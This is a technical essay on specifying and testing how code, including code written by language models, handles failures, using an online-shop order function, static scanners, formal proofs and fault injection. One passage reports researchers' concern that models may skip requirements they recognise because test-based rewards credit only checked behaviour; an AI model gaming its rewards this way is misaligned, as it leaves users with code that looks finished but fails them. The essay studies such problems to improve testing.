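
The following function handles an order in an online shop. It charges the customer's card, writes a row to the orders table and emails a receipt.

```python
def place_order(order, gateway, db, mailer):
    charge = gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)
    db.insert_order(order.id, charge.id)
    mailer.send_receipt(order.email, order.total)
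    return "confirmed"
```

This naive version works when nothing fails. It has no error handlers, so every exception goes to the caller. That is right if the bank declines the card, because nothing has happened yet. But if the database rejects the row, the shop has the money and no record of the order, much as with `pay`. If the mail server is down, the order is complete but the customer sees an error page and may order again.

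The hardest case is a charge that succeeds but whose reply never arrives. The function raises a `TimeoutError`, just as it would if the request had never reached the gateway. A customer who tries again may pay twice, while a shop that assumes the payment went through may ship goods that nobody paid for.

Wrapping the whole body in a `try` block and returning "confirmed" from the `except` block would make the function catch too many errors. It would confirm orders even when the card is declined, which is the one case the naive version gets right.

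A failure specification for `place_order` could look like this:

| Fault | What the function must do | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The total is zero or negative | Raise `ValueError` before contacting the gateway | No charge, order row or receipt |
| The bank declines the card | Raise `CardDeclined` without retrying | No charge, order row or receipt |
| The gateway refuses every connection | Retry twice with randomised exponential backoff, then raise `PaymentUnavailable` | No charge, order row or receipt |
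| The charge succeeds but the reply never arrives | Retry with the same idempotency key and continue when a reply comes | One charge, one order row, one receipt |
| No attempt gets a reply | Save the key for a later check and return "pending" | At most one charge, one order row with the status "pending", no receipt |
| The database rejects the order row | Refund the charge and raise `OrderFailed` | One charge, one full refund, no order row or receipt |
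| The refund fails too | Alert staff and raise `RefundFailed` | A record of the charge somewhere outside the database |
| The mail server is down | Queue the receipt and return "confirmed" | One charge, one order row, one receipt in the queue |
| Something kills the process, and the same order runs again within 24 hours | Finish the order | One charge, one order row, one or two receipts |

The naive version fully meets only the row for a declined card.

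Some entries are business decisions. Another shop might keep the payment and enter the order by hand instead of refunding the customer. The exception names and the number of retries are also arbitrary. The last column is less arbitrary, and a test can check it for any implementation by counting charges, rows and receipts.

The last row allows a second receipt but not a second charge. A program can easily do something at most once, by trying only once, or at least once, by repeating it until it gets confirmation. Doing it exactly once is harder, as AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains, so the specification allows a duplicate email, which is only a small nuisance.

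### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a price to $10 is idempotent, but charging a card $10 is not. An idempotency key lets a program repeat a charge safely:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop creates a unique key and saves it with the order.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The gateway stores its response under that key.
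4. If the same key arrives again, the gateway returns the stored response and does not charge the card a second time.

In `place_order`, the call would become `gateway.charge(order.card, order.total, idempotency_key=order.payment_key)`. If a retry loop created a new key for each attempt, the gateway would treat every attempt as a new payment. A key kept only in memory would be lost if the process died.

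Stripe's *Advanced error handling* sets out the payment company's detailed rules for its own service. A key can be random or derived from something like a shopping cart ID. A retry must use the same key and parameters, or Stripe returns an error. In version 1 of its API, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and the same request could then cause a second charge. A program that still has no answer by then should look up what happened to the payment instead of retrying with the old key or a new one.

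Version 1 of Stripe's API also stores error responses once it has begun to carry out a request. If Stripe's server fails partway through a charge and returns a "500" error, retrying with the same idempotency key returns the same error, even if the charge went through. The program therefore has to treat the outcome as unknown and look up the charge. In version 2, a retry makes Stripe try to complete the failed work, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. A specification should name the version the code calls, because the correct handler depends on it.

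Stored errors also affect customers whose cards the bank has declined. If a customer switches to another card, the shop needs a new key, but only once it knows the earlier payment failed. Each key should therefore identify one attempt to pay, including its retries, rather than the whole order.

The database's reply can get lost too. If the orders table accepts each order ID only once, the function can check whether the row exists before it refunds anything.

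### What a test may fairly demand

It is fair to expect a developer who has the table to follow all of it, but it is less clear what is fair to test for when a model's prompt asked only for a function that charges a card, saves an order and emails a receipt.

Benchmarks already contain many tests that demand more than the task states. Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests. The models sorted the tests' requirements into those settled by the description, those settled by convention or existing code, and those left open. If both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests, the researchers flagged the task. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly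 flagged 4% of the others.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, after which 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests let more through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The figures cover every kind of requirement, so they don't show how often the dispute is about failure behaviour. But the judges' scale is useful for failure tests. On it, a standard exception type counts as something a careful reader would infer, and an exact error message counts as an arbitrary choice.

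Making tests more lenient can leave their checks too weak. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies of oracles written by models, found that 38 reported weak or missing checks and only 11 reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. According to the review, these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs.

The simplest way to make a failure test fair is to tell the model what the test requires. Zhong and colleagues did this by showing each model the exception tests for the code it had to restore. For each of the five models in that study, the table gives the share of first attempts that passed all the developers' tests, and the share that also passed tests from two automatic test generators.

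| Model | Method and exception tests only | With extra information about the code | With extra information, including generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b | 55.4% | 60.2% | 46.0% |
| Phi-4 14b | 61.6% | 74.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7b | 64.5% | 76.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32b | 73.4% | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 82.7% | 95.0% | 77.3% |

The models did not see the generated tests, which averaged 77 per method. With those tests included, GPT-5 Mini's lead over the larger Qwen model fell from nine percentage points to less than two.

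The researchers also compared the larger Qwen model's passing code with the original by hand, with help from Claude Opus 5. With the extra information, the model wrote passing code for 263 methods, and for 65 of them the code behaved differently from the original. In about 41 of the 65, it accepted something that the original rejected. One of these methods is from a library for the blogging site Tumblr, where a video post can have either an embed code or a video file, but not both. The developers' test set the embed code to "something" and then supplied a file. The model's code rejected that combination but accepted a file alongside an empty embed code, which the original rejected.

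It is debatable whether an empty embed code should count as an embed code, so not all 65 differences are clear mistakes. But the case shows how little a single example specifies. The model passed more often when it was given extra information about the code, but about a quarter of its passing solutions differed from the original whether or not it had that information. The benchmark also mostly covers code that signals errors, since only 15 of the 331 exception statements that the researchers removed were in `try`-`catch` blocks.

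Stating requirements in words can also reveal that existing tests conflict with them. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 access to a database of security requirements, many of them about rejecting bad input. On 59 Python tasks from a benchmark called DualGauge, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20.

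Of the 23 tasks that newly passed all their security tests, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributed seven of these failures to code that enforced a requirement the test did not account for, and only two to mistakes by the model. The others came from details that the task had not specified or from problems in running the code. In a separate experiment on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used "pass1". Another rejected the test's login request because it included a field that the task's specification did not list.

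These attributions are open to dispute. Farinha designed the requirements database and classified the failures alone after seeing the results. Only one of the seven conflicts involved a cited standard, while the other six were based on what Farinha considered defensible practice. The study shows that tests sometimes fail code because it checks inputs carefully, but the sample is too small to show how often.

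DualGauge also passed code that handled bad input poorly. One task asked for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers and reports an error instead of looping endlessly. The version written with the requirements rejected a request for the 10^15th number within a fifth of a second. The version written without them, given the same request, ran until the test system stopped it after a minute, but the language model that judged the results passed both.

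**Testing only universal duties.** Users' prompts seldom mention timeouts, so many users want to know how generated code handles failures that the prompt leaves out. A prompt that states every requirement can't test this. A tester can instead keep the prompt plain and check only duties that any reasonable developer would accept, such as not reporting success for a failed operation, not charging a customer twice for one order, and not destroying data without permission.

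It is difficult to decide what belongs on that list. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' own behaviour to decide. It describes a system that writes new tests for code that has already passed a benchmark. If a prompt implies a requirement without stating it, code can fail for ignoring it only if at least half the models met it, on the reasoning that a requirement most models infer must be possible to infer.

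The rule works well for arbitrary details. In one task, a monitoring program had to announce that a website had recovered after two successful checks in a row. The reference solution reset its counter to zero before announcing this, but all seven of the models' solutions the researchers examined reported a count of two. The prompt did not specify which count to report, so under the rule the models' solutions were not penalized for the difference.

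The rule works less well for duties that most models neglect. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip a requirement they recognise, because rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that no test checks. If most models ignored lost replies, charging customers twice would not count as a failure under the rule. The harm caused by breaking a duty is a better basis for making it universal.

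A benchmark can also run each task with and without the requirements and report the results separately. BaxBench does this for security. Farinha reports that, in BaxBench's published results, 56.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's programs were both correct and secure with a plain prompt, compared with 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses the tests would check. The difference suggests that the model could avoid some of these weaknesses but did not do so without being asked. It does not show how the model would handle weaknesses that the prompt left out.

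The same design would suit failure behaviour, for example by prompting with and without a request for crash safety. It needs twice as many runs, and the two conditions need different oracles. With a plain prompt, a test of `place_order` could fairly fail code that confirms an order after a declined card or charges twice after a lost reply. The test could fairly require two retries or a "pending" status only if the prompt included the table.

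## Checking error handlers without running the code

Static analysis, which checks code without running it, can find some mistakes in error handlers. For example, the handler in `pay` only writes a line to a log, and a short program can find every handler like it without a test, a fake gateway or a failure specification. This takes seconds, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Three patterns in the handler

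Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator to find the three trivial mistakes from their outage study. It reads Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, and works as follows:

1. It goes through the program one instruction at a time. For each instruction that can throw an exception, it finds the `catch` block that would receive the exception and records the pair.
2. It gives a warning if the block is empty or only writes to a log.
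3. It gives a warning if the block's source code contains "TODO" or "FIXME".
4. It gives a warning if the block catches a general class such as `Throwable`, could receive several more specific exceptions, and calls `abort` or `System.exit()`.

A text search could find most of the empty blocks and "TODO" comments. Checking the rule about shutting down requires the recorded pairs, because the result depends on which exceptions can reach the handler.

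An empty handler is sometimes correct. For example, a program may set a variable to null, try to assign it a value, ignore any exception and then test for null on the next line. So Aspirator does not report an empty handler if the `try` block changes a variable and the code just after the `catch` block checks it. It also allows one if the `try` block ends by returning or leaving a loop and more code follows the handler, since that code runs only after an exception. The researchers also set it to ignore missing-file exceptions and errors in methods that close or clean up.

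They ran Aspirator on nine systems with 36,745 handlers between them. Each system took under 15 seconds on a laptop.

| Pattern | Bugs | Bad practices |
|---|---|---|
| Error ignored or only logged | 101 | 354 |
| Shutdown on too broad a class of errors | 4 | 14 |
| "TODO" or "FIXME" in the handler | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 121 | 379 |

The researchers called a warning a bug only if they were sure that the handler could lead to a failure. They called it a bad practice if they could not judge it without knowing the system better. One of the riskier handlers they found, in HBase, was empty apart from the comment "Will never happen". The code inside the `try` block built a time range from `timestamp` to `timestamp + 1` and threw an exception if the end came before the start. Adding one to the largest possible timestamp produces a negative number, so the exception could happen, and ignoring it could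 have lost data.

Another 115 warnings, or 19% of the total, were false positives. Most arose because Aspirator doesn't follow calls between methods, so it misses checks made inside a called method. The researchers reported 171 cases to the systems' developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70 and rejected 17. All the rejections were among the 87 reported bad practices. If developers had rejected the same share of the unreported bad practices, the false-positive rate would have been nearly 30%.

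These results also give a minimum for the share of handlers that are wrong. About one handler in 300, and about one in 110 in HDFS, contained a definite bug that a reader could spot at a glance. These bugs remained even though most of the systems already ran FindBugs, a tool with over 400 rules, on every change. Yuan and colleagues calculated that Aspirator could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems they had studied. That is weaker evidence, because they had derived Aspirator's rules from those same failures.

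The log-only rule is easy to copy for Python:

```python
import ast, sys

LOGGERS = ("log.", "logger.", "logging.", "print")

def does_nothing(stmt):
    if isinstance(stmt, ast.Expr) and isinstance(stmt.value, ast.Call):
        return ast.unparse(stmt.value.func).startswith(LOGGERS)
    return isinstance(stmt, ast.Pass)

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
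        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler) and all(map(does_nothing, node.body)):
            print(path, node.lineno, "ignores the error")
```

The script flags the handler in `pay`. It has none of Aspirator's exemptions, so it will produce more false positives.

### A scanner for code that hides its own failures

A handler can do slightly more than write to a log and still be just as harmful. This example is lightly adapted from *AIRA*:

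```python
def save_profile(data):
    try:
        persist(data)
        return {"status": "ok"}
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not save profile")
        return {"status": "ok"}
```

Neither the script nor Aspirator's rules would flag this handler, because it contains a `return` statement as well as the log message. AIRA checks for code that returns a success value after a critical operation has failed. Its 15 checks look for breaches of "failure truthfulness", meaning that a system's outputs "accurately represent its internal success or failure state". `save_profile` is functionally correct but lacks failure truthfulness, because it returns "ok" whether or not it saved anything.

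Other checks flag functions that return `None` both when nothing exists and when the lookup failed, start-up code that catches an error and carries on, and write operations that are retried without protection against duplicates. The scanner applies 13 of the checks to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript and leaves two to a human reviewer.

*AIRA* labels its version of the snippet "AI-typical" and pairs it with a "human-typical" one that raises an exception, but both are illustrations. People wrote the HBase handler that logged "split failed" and continued, so finding out whether models do this more often requires counting such handlers in code written by each.

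William Parris, AIRA's only author, made such a count. The AI-attributed files came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. The human files came from GitHub pull requests, filtered to remove those with signs of AI use. Parris matched the two groups by language and file size, which left 955 files in each. The scanner reported 415 high-severity findings in the AI-attributed files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human files (0.242 per file), a ratio of 1.8.

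| Language | AI-attributed, high-severity findings per file | Human, high-severity findings per file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.9 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.3 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.4 |

The excess is clearest for exception handling, with 263 failed checks in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the human ones. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, with 96 failures to the AI-attributed files' 80, and the two groups were about level on several other checks. If the scanner were simply penalizing the style of AI-written code, the gap would probably have been more uniform.

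However, Parris designed the checks to test a hypothesis about how training produces these patterns, after noticing them in AI-assisted projects. The checks therefore probably cover models' typical mistakes better than people's. The rules also determine severity, and seven of the 13 automated checks rate everything they find as high. The ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3 when findings of every severity are included.

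The findings are also only pattern matches, and nobody established how many were bugs. Yuan and colleagues inspected each of Aspirator's warnings and asked developers about many of them, but AIRA's comparison has no such step. *AIRA* acknowledges that some flagged code is intentional and that a person has to review every finding before changing anything. The ratio between the two groups could still be right if both had the same share of false positives, but nobody has measured that share in either group.

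In a side experiment, Parris had a language model, MiniMax M2, apply the same checks to some of the files. In one file, the model passed all seven checks that the scanner had marked as failed, and in another it passed all eight. *AIRA* interprets this as the model overlooking hidden failures. It could equally mean that the scanner was wrong, and there is no way to tell without a human verdict on those 15 checks.

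The number of findings per file also rises when files contain more handlers, even if the handlers are no worse. If agents wrote twice as many handlers per file as people and got the same proportion wrong, their files would contain twice as many findings. A rate per handler, which Aspirator's published figures allow, would show whether the handlers themselves are worse.

The repositories may differ too. Parris did not match the files by project age, and *AIRA* notes that the matching also left out domain, framework and the file's role in its system. A web service that calls other services needs more handlers than a library for parsing dates, so if agents work more on web services, their files will contain more findings for that reason alone. The scanner also cannot identify who wrote a line, and people may have written most of a file in an agent's pull request.

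The AI-attributed files came from only 135 repositories, compared with 279 for the human files. Parris took at most four human files from any one repository, but the AI-attributed group averaged seven, so a few badly written projects could have raised its total. In an earlier pilot with 300 files in each group, a single TypeScript file had a similar effect, contributing 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human group. The pilot also found similar rates in the two groups' Python files (0.11 and 0.12 findings per file), whereas the larger study found more than twice as many in AI-attributed code.

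AIRA's result therefore supports only the claim that files from agents' pull requests contain more of these patterns than human files of similar length. It does not establish that a model would handle errors worse than a person given the same task.

Static tools can also give different results from tools that check the code as it runs. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by people with programs written by three families of language models. Sanitizers, which watch a running program for errors such as reading outside an array, flagged 9.3% of the models' compiled programs and 2.6% of the human ones. Clang-tidy, a static checker, flagged about 28% to 34% of the models' programs and 59% of the human ones. Using clang-tidy alone would therefore have reversed the ranking of the two groups, though these tools look for general defects rather than bad error handlers.

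### Scoring handlers by their likeness to human ones

A researcher can compare a model's handler with one that a developer wrote for the same code, instead of looking for bad patterns. Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for Android apps in *CATCHALL*. Their system, CatchAll, gives a language model a `try` block, a list of exceptions that the calls in the block tend to throw, the chain of function calls around the block, and a template drawn from similar handlers in other projects. The model then writes the `catch` block.

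The study used two similarity measures on 1,000 handlers to compare the model's version with the developer's. CodeBLEU compares wording, syntax and data flow on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measure compares intents, such as logging, retrying or rethrowing. It divides the number of intents the two handlers share by the number that appear in either. If the developer's handler logs and retries while the model's only logs, the score is 1/2.

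Tao and colleagues also tested 100 more cases by inserting generated handlers into four apps and running unit tests that triggered the exceptions. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. RepoCoder is an older system that retrieves related code from the same project.

| Method | CodeBLEU | Shared intents | Cases that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatchAll | 0.31 | 60.1% | 29% |
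| RepoCoder | 0.27 | 48.0% | 25% |
| RepoCoder, one round only | 0.27 | 36.9% | 21% |
| Plain prompt | 0.24 | 46.8% | 13% |

CatchAll came first on all three measures, but the intent score did not reliably predict how the other methods ranked on tests passed. The plain prompt scored ten points higher on intent than the one-round version of RepoCoder but passed fewer tests. The same reversal appeared with a second model, DeepSeek-V3. With only 100 cases, the difference in tests passed could be partly due to chance.

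A small difference in text can also decide whether a handler works. If a call throws a `TimeoutException` and the handler catches `FileNotFoundException`, the handler never runs, however closely the rest of it resembles the developer's. When Tao and colleagues removed the list of likely exceptions, CodeBLEU fell by about a fifth, from 0.31 to 0.25, and the share of cases that passed fell by more than two thirds, from 29% to 9%.

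A more basic problem is that the developer's handler may be wrong. If the reference were the HBase handler that only logged "split failed", a model that copied it would get full marks, while a model that also retried the split, as in the developers' fix, would score 1/2 for intent. Tao and colleagues chose popular apps as a sign of quality, but HBase is also popular and still had this faulty handler. Similarity to the developer's code shows how well a model has learned a project's habits, including any bad ones.

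### What machine-checked proof adds

Formal verification is a much stronger kind of static check. Someone writes a specification in a mathematical language, together with a model of how the code executes, and then proves that the code meets the specification. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq confirms every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. The proof covers all the inputs in the specification, including those nobody thought to test.

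Formal verification used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a function many random inputs and wait for a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted these tests automatically into specifications, and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs guarantee that, for any input under 64 MB, the program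 exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

For crashes caused by malformed files, this is better than any amount of testing, because no such file below the size limit can crash those programs through the proved entry points. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the library reports the error to its caller. `pay` never crashes when the gateway fails, so it could satisfy a no-crash specification. To reject `pay`, the specification would need a rule such as "returns 'paid' only if a charge succeeded".

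A dependency that fails is harder to cover than a bad input, because the proof can only take account of failures that the model includes. Suppose someone wants to prove that a version of `place_order` never charges a customer twice. It has no idempotency key, and after a `TimeoutError` it tries again. The model has to list what a call to the gateway can do:

| What happens | What the program receives | Charges made |
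|---|---|---|
| The gateway accepts the card | A receipt | 1 |
| The bank declines the card | `CardDeclined` | 0 |
| The request gets lost | `TimeoutError` | 0 |
| The reply gets lost | `TimeoutError` | 1 |

The proof succeeds if the last row is left out, because every timeout then means that no charge took place. When the row is included, the proof fails for the same code, because a lost reply followed by an accepted card produces two charges. A proof for a version that uses an idempotency key would also need a model of how the gateway handles a repeated key. If that model assumed that keys last forever, the proof would be valid but would not apply to a gateway like Stripe's, where keys can expire.

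*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that as proofs get easier to produce, the specification and the model become the difficult part. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, but other projects support their point. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's code. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules about how the processor behaves. People have to review those lines, because the proof checker can't detect a mistake in them if they consistently describe the wrong thing.

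The software that a verified program runs on can have bugs too. *log who watches the watchers* describes how random inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the program ran on. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", which is a good reason to ask which property somebody proved and for what environment.

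Even an unfinished proof can help check how code handles failures, because its writer must decide what should happen in unusual cases. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 translated functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean and proved statements about them. Python's manual has little detail on cases such as an error halfway through an update, but the proof checker rejects any proof that leaves a case out. The agents first compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs to catch translation errors. With about 16% of the interpreter done, the work had led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

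### What needs a running program

Reading the code is enough to show that many error handlers are wrong, such as one in `place_order` that catches every exception and returns "confirmed". A reader or a tool can also detect that a retry loop creates a new idempotency key for each attempt, or that the function never requests a refund when the database rejects the order row.

Other parts of the specification depend on facts outside the source code. The gateway's library might raise its own exception class when a reply gets lost, in which case a handler for `TimeoutError` looks right but never runs. The gateway might reject a refund for a charge made a second earlier. If the process is killed, the result depends on what had already reached the disk. A tester who knew these facts could put them into a model and prove something about it, but the usual way to learn them is to make the call fail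 and observe what happens.

Pattern checks also have nothing to examine where a handler is missing, so Aspirator's rules and the Python script would produce no warnings about the naive `place_order`, despite its faults.

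## Injecting failures into generated code

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a program's environment and observing what the program does. It works even on a function with no error handlers, and it lets evaluators trace a failure from the failed call to the data the program leaves behind.

### The procedure

1. Run the program with valid input and everything working. Record every call it makes to something outside itself, what it returns and what it stores.
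2. List the calls in the recording, then search the source code for any that the normal run did not make, such as a refund.
3. Choose the fault types that each call could plausibly suffer.
4. Reset all stored data, inject one fault into one call and run the program again.
5. Compare the returned result and the stored data with the failure specification, then go back to step 4 for the next fault.

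| Fault type | What the injector does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error before the effect | Raises an exception without making the call | The gateway refuses the connection |
| Effect with a lost reply | Makes the call, discards the reply and raises a timeout | The gateway charges the card, but the shop never hears back |
| Delay | Makes the call and holds back the reply | The gateway takes 30 seconds to answer |
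| Malformed reply | Makes the call and returns something unusable | The reply has no charge ID |
| Exhausted resource | Uses up something the call needs | The disk is full |

A delay longer than the program's own time limit has the same effect as a lost reply. If the program has no time limit, it may hang, so the test needs its own.

Testers often simulate a timeout with a mock, a stand-in object that raises `TimeoutError` as soon as the program calls it. No charge ever takes place with such a mock, so a program that charges twice after a lost reply would pass. To simulate a lost reply, the injector has to make the call and then discard the answer:

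```python
class Faulty:
    def __init__(self, service, method, fault):
        self.service, self.method, self.fault = service, method, fault
        self.done = False

    def __getattr__(self, name):
        real = getattr(self.service, name)
        if name != self.method:
            return real

        def call(*args, **kwargs):
            if self.fault == "refused":
                raise ConnectionRefusedError
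            reply = real(*args, **kwargs)
            if self.done:
                return reply
            self.done = True
            if self.fault == "reply lost":
                raise TimeoutError
            return None              # an empty reply
        return call
```

The test passes `Faulty(gateway, "charge", "reply lost")` to the function in place of the gateway. This wraps a fake gateway that records each charge, so the test can count them afterwards. A refusal fault lasts for the whole run, but the lost-reply and empty-reply faults affect only the first reply.

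### Nine scenarios for the order function

`place_order` makes three outside calls: it charges the card, inserts the order row and sends the receipt. Trying the injector's three fault types on each call gives nine scenarios. The naive version has no handlers. A repaired version might look like this:

```python
def place_order(order, gateway, db, mailer, outbox):
    charge, maybe_charged = None, False
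    for longest_wait in (0, 1, 2):
        time.sleep(random.uniform(0, longest_wait))
        try:
            charge = gateway.charge(order.card, order.total,
                                    idempotency_key=order.payment_key)
            if charge:
                break
            maybe_charged = True
        except ConnectionRefusedError:
            pass
        except TimeoutError:
            maybe_charged = True
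    if not charge:
        if not maybe_charged:
            raise PaymentUnavailable
        db.insert_order(order.id, order.payment_key, status="pending")
        return "pending"
    try:
        db.insert_order(order.id, charge.id)
    except OSError:                  # includes refusals and timeouts
        gateway.refund(charge.id)
        raise OrderFailed
    try:
        mailer.send_receipt(order.email, order.total)
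    except OSError:
        outbox.add(order.email, order.total)
    return "confirmed"
```

The failure specification covers only four of the nine scenarios: the three refusals and the lost reply from the gateway. In the other five, every call the injector disturbs has already taken effect. A natural extension of the specification would require the function to return "confirmed" and leave one charge, one order row and one or two receipts.

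| Call | Fault | Naive version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Refused | Fails: gives up without retrying | Meets it |
| Charge | Reply lost | Fails: one charge, no order row | Meets it |
| Charge | Reply empty | Fails: one charge, no order row | Meets it |
| Order row | Refused | Fails: one charge, no refund | Meets it |
| Order row | Reply lost | Fails: order saved, but the customer sees an error | Fails: refunds an order that is in the database |
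| Order row | Reply empty | Meets it | Meets it |
| Receipt | Refused | Fails: order saved, but no receipt sent or queued | Meets it |
| Receipt | Reply lost | Fails: order complete, but the customer sees an error | Meets it, with a second receipt |
| Receipt | Reply empty | Meets it | Meets it |

The naive version meets the specification in two of the nine scenarios, and only because it ignores what the database and the mail server return. The repaired version meets it in eight. It fails when the database times out, because it refunds the customer even though the row may exist, and the shop could then ship goods whose price it has just refunded. This mistake is easy to miss in a review because a refund is the right response when the database rejects the row. The function should look up the order ID before refunding anything, which would make it meet the specification in all nine scenarios.

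These scenarios also show why step 5 covers stored data. Suppose a model wraps the naive version in a `try` block and always returns "confirmed". That is the correct return value in seven of the nine scenarios, so a test that checked only the return value would score this version far above the naive one. If the test also counted charges, rows and receipts, this version would pass in only three scenarios.

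### Working forwards from the inputs or backwards from the handler

The procedure above is top-down because the tester starts the program from its inputs and injects faults as it runs. In bottom-up testing, the tester chooses a particular handler and constructs a situation that reaches it.

In the repaired `place_order`, for example, a coverage report would show that none of the nine scenarios runs the line that returns "pending". Working backwards from that line, a tester would find that it runs only if all three attempts end without a usable reply and at least one of them might have charged the card. The test therefore has to lose three replies in a row. An injector that loses only the first would never reach the line.

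Yuan and colleagues argued for bottom-up testing because random injection was unlikely to run many of the faulty handlers in their outage study. Those handlers ran only if the system was already in a rare state. In the HBase case where a rare exception shut down the whole cluster, a server opened a region of a table, the master recorded the region as open, and the server died. A second server then opened the same region, and trying to record it as open again raised the exception. A tester who starts from that handler only has to work out when a region could already be on record as open. The researchers added that 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time, where there are too many possible input sequences to manage.

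This argument applies best to mature software that has already been through error injection. A newly generated function still has its easy mistakes, and simple top-down injection will find many of them.

Top-down tools also don't have to choose injection points at random. LFI makes calls to software libraries fail, while FATE and DESTINI are a pair of tools for testing how cloud systems recover. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that these tools inject errors only at appropriate points and avoid duplicates. FATE gives each combination of place and fault an identifier and tries dissimilar combinations first. DESTINI lets developers write the expected recovery behaviour as short rules.

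Legolas, a later tool presented in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (Wu, Pan and Huang, 2024), deals more directly with rare states. It infers a simplified set of states for the program and uses them to decide where to inject failures. It found 20 new bugs in the latest releases of six extensively tested systems, so top-down injection could still find bugs in mature software.

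Bottom-up testing can miss failures too, because it starts from existing handlers. If the refund in the repaired `place_order` fails, the exception escapes, although the specification requires the function to alert staff. A coverage report would not show the missing handler, but a tester would find the problem by listing the outside calls again after the repair and noticing that `refund` is new. For a function of this size, it takes little work to inject a fault into every call and then write a test for each handler line that remains uncovered.

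### Testing retries with existing unit tests

Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, combined the two directions to test retry code in large Java systems. They first studied 70 retry bugs that developers had confirmed. The causes were split almost evenly among misjudging which errors to retry (36%), retrying too soon or without limit (33%), and carrying out the retry incorrectly, for example without cleaning up after the first attempt (31%). Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the projects' unit tests involved retries.

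Their tool, Wasabi, works as follows:

1. A static analyser and GPT-4 search the source code for places where a failed call leads to a retry.
2. Wasabi runs the existing test suite once and records which tests reach those places.
3. It picks a test for each place and runs it with the call throwing an exception, once in one run and up to 100 times in another.
4. It reports a bug if the program retries 100 times or for more than 15 minutes, if it doesn't pause between attempts, or if the test ends with a different exception from the injected one.

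Injecting a single exception tests whether the program recovers properly, while injecting 100 tests whether it ever stops retrying. In one HDFS test, the handler for a single network exception crashed because it tried to log the program's state, including some objects that did not exist yet.

This method produced 63 reports across eight systems, of which the researchers judged 42 to be real bugs: 20 retries without a limit, 17 without a pause and five faulty recoveries. The other 21 were false alarms. One flagged an HDFS retry for having no pause, which was reasonable because the retry contacted a different machine. There would have been far more false alarms without the rule about different exceptions, because in about 90% of the crashes the test had ended with the injected exception, which is usually correct behaviour once a program has given up.

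Wasabi has two limits that matter for generated code. It relies on existing tests to reach the retry code, and they reached only 135 of the 323 retry structures it identified. Coverage could be worse for coding agents' work, since only about half of the pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues studied changed any tests. Wasabi also throws its exception just before the call would run, so it never simulates a lost reply. A version of `place_order` that created a new idempotency key for each attempt would pass all of Wasabi's checks but still charge customers twice if the reply to a successful charge were lost.

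### Choosing realistic faults

Injecting a fault that could never happen doesn't help a tester, and it may lead a developer to add an unnecessary handler. Past bugs are the best guide to which faults are realistic. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) tested whether language models could learn realistic faults from past bugs. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder on 5,007 real bugs from Python projects, then had the models introduce bugs into OpenStack, a system for running private clouds. They compared the results with ProFIPy's, a tool that applies fixed rules such as deleting a call.

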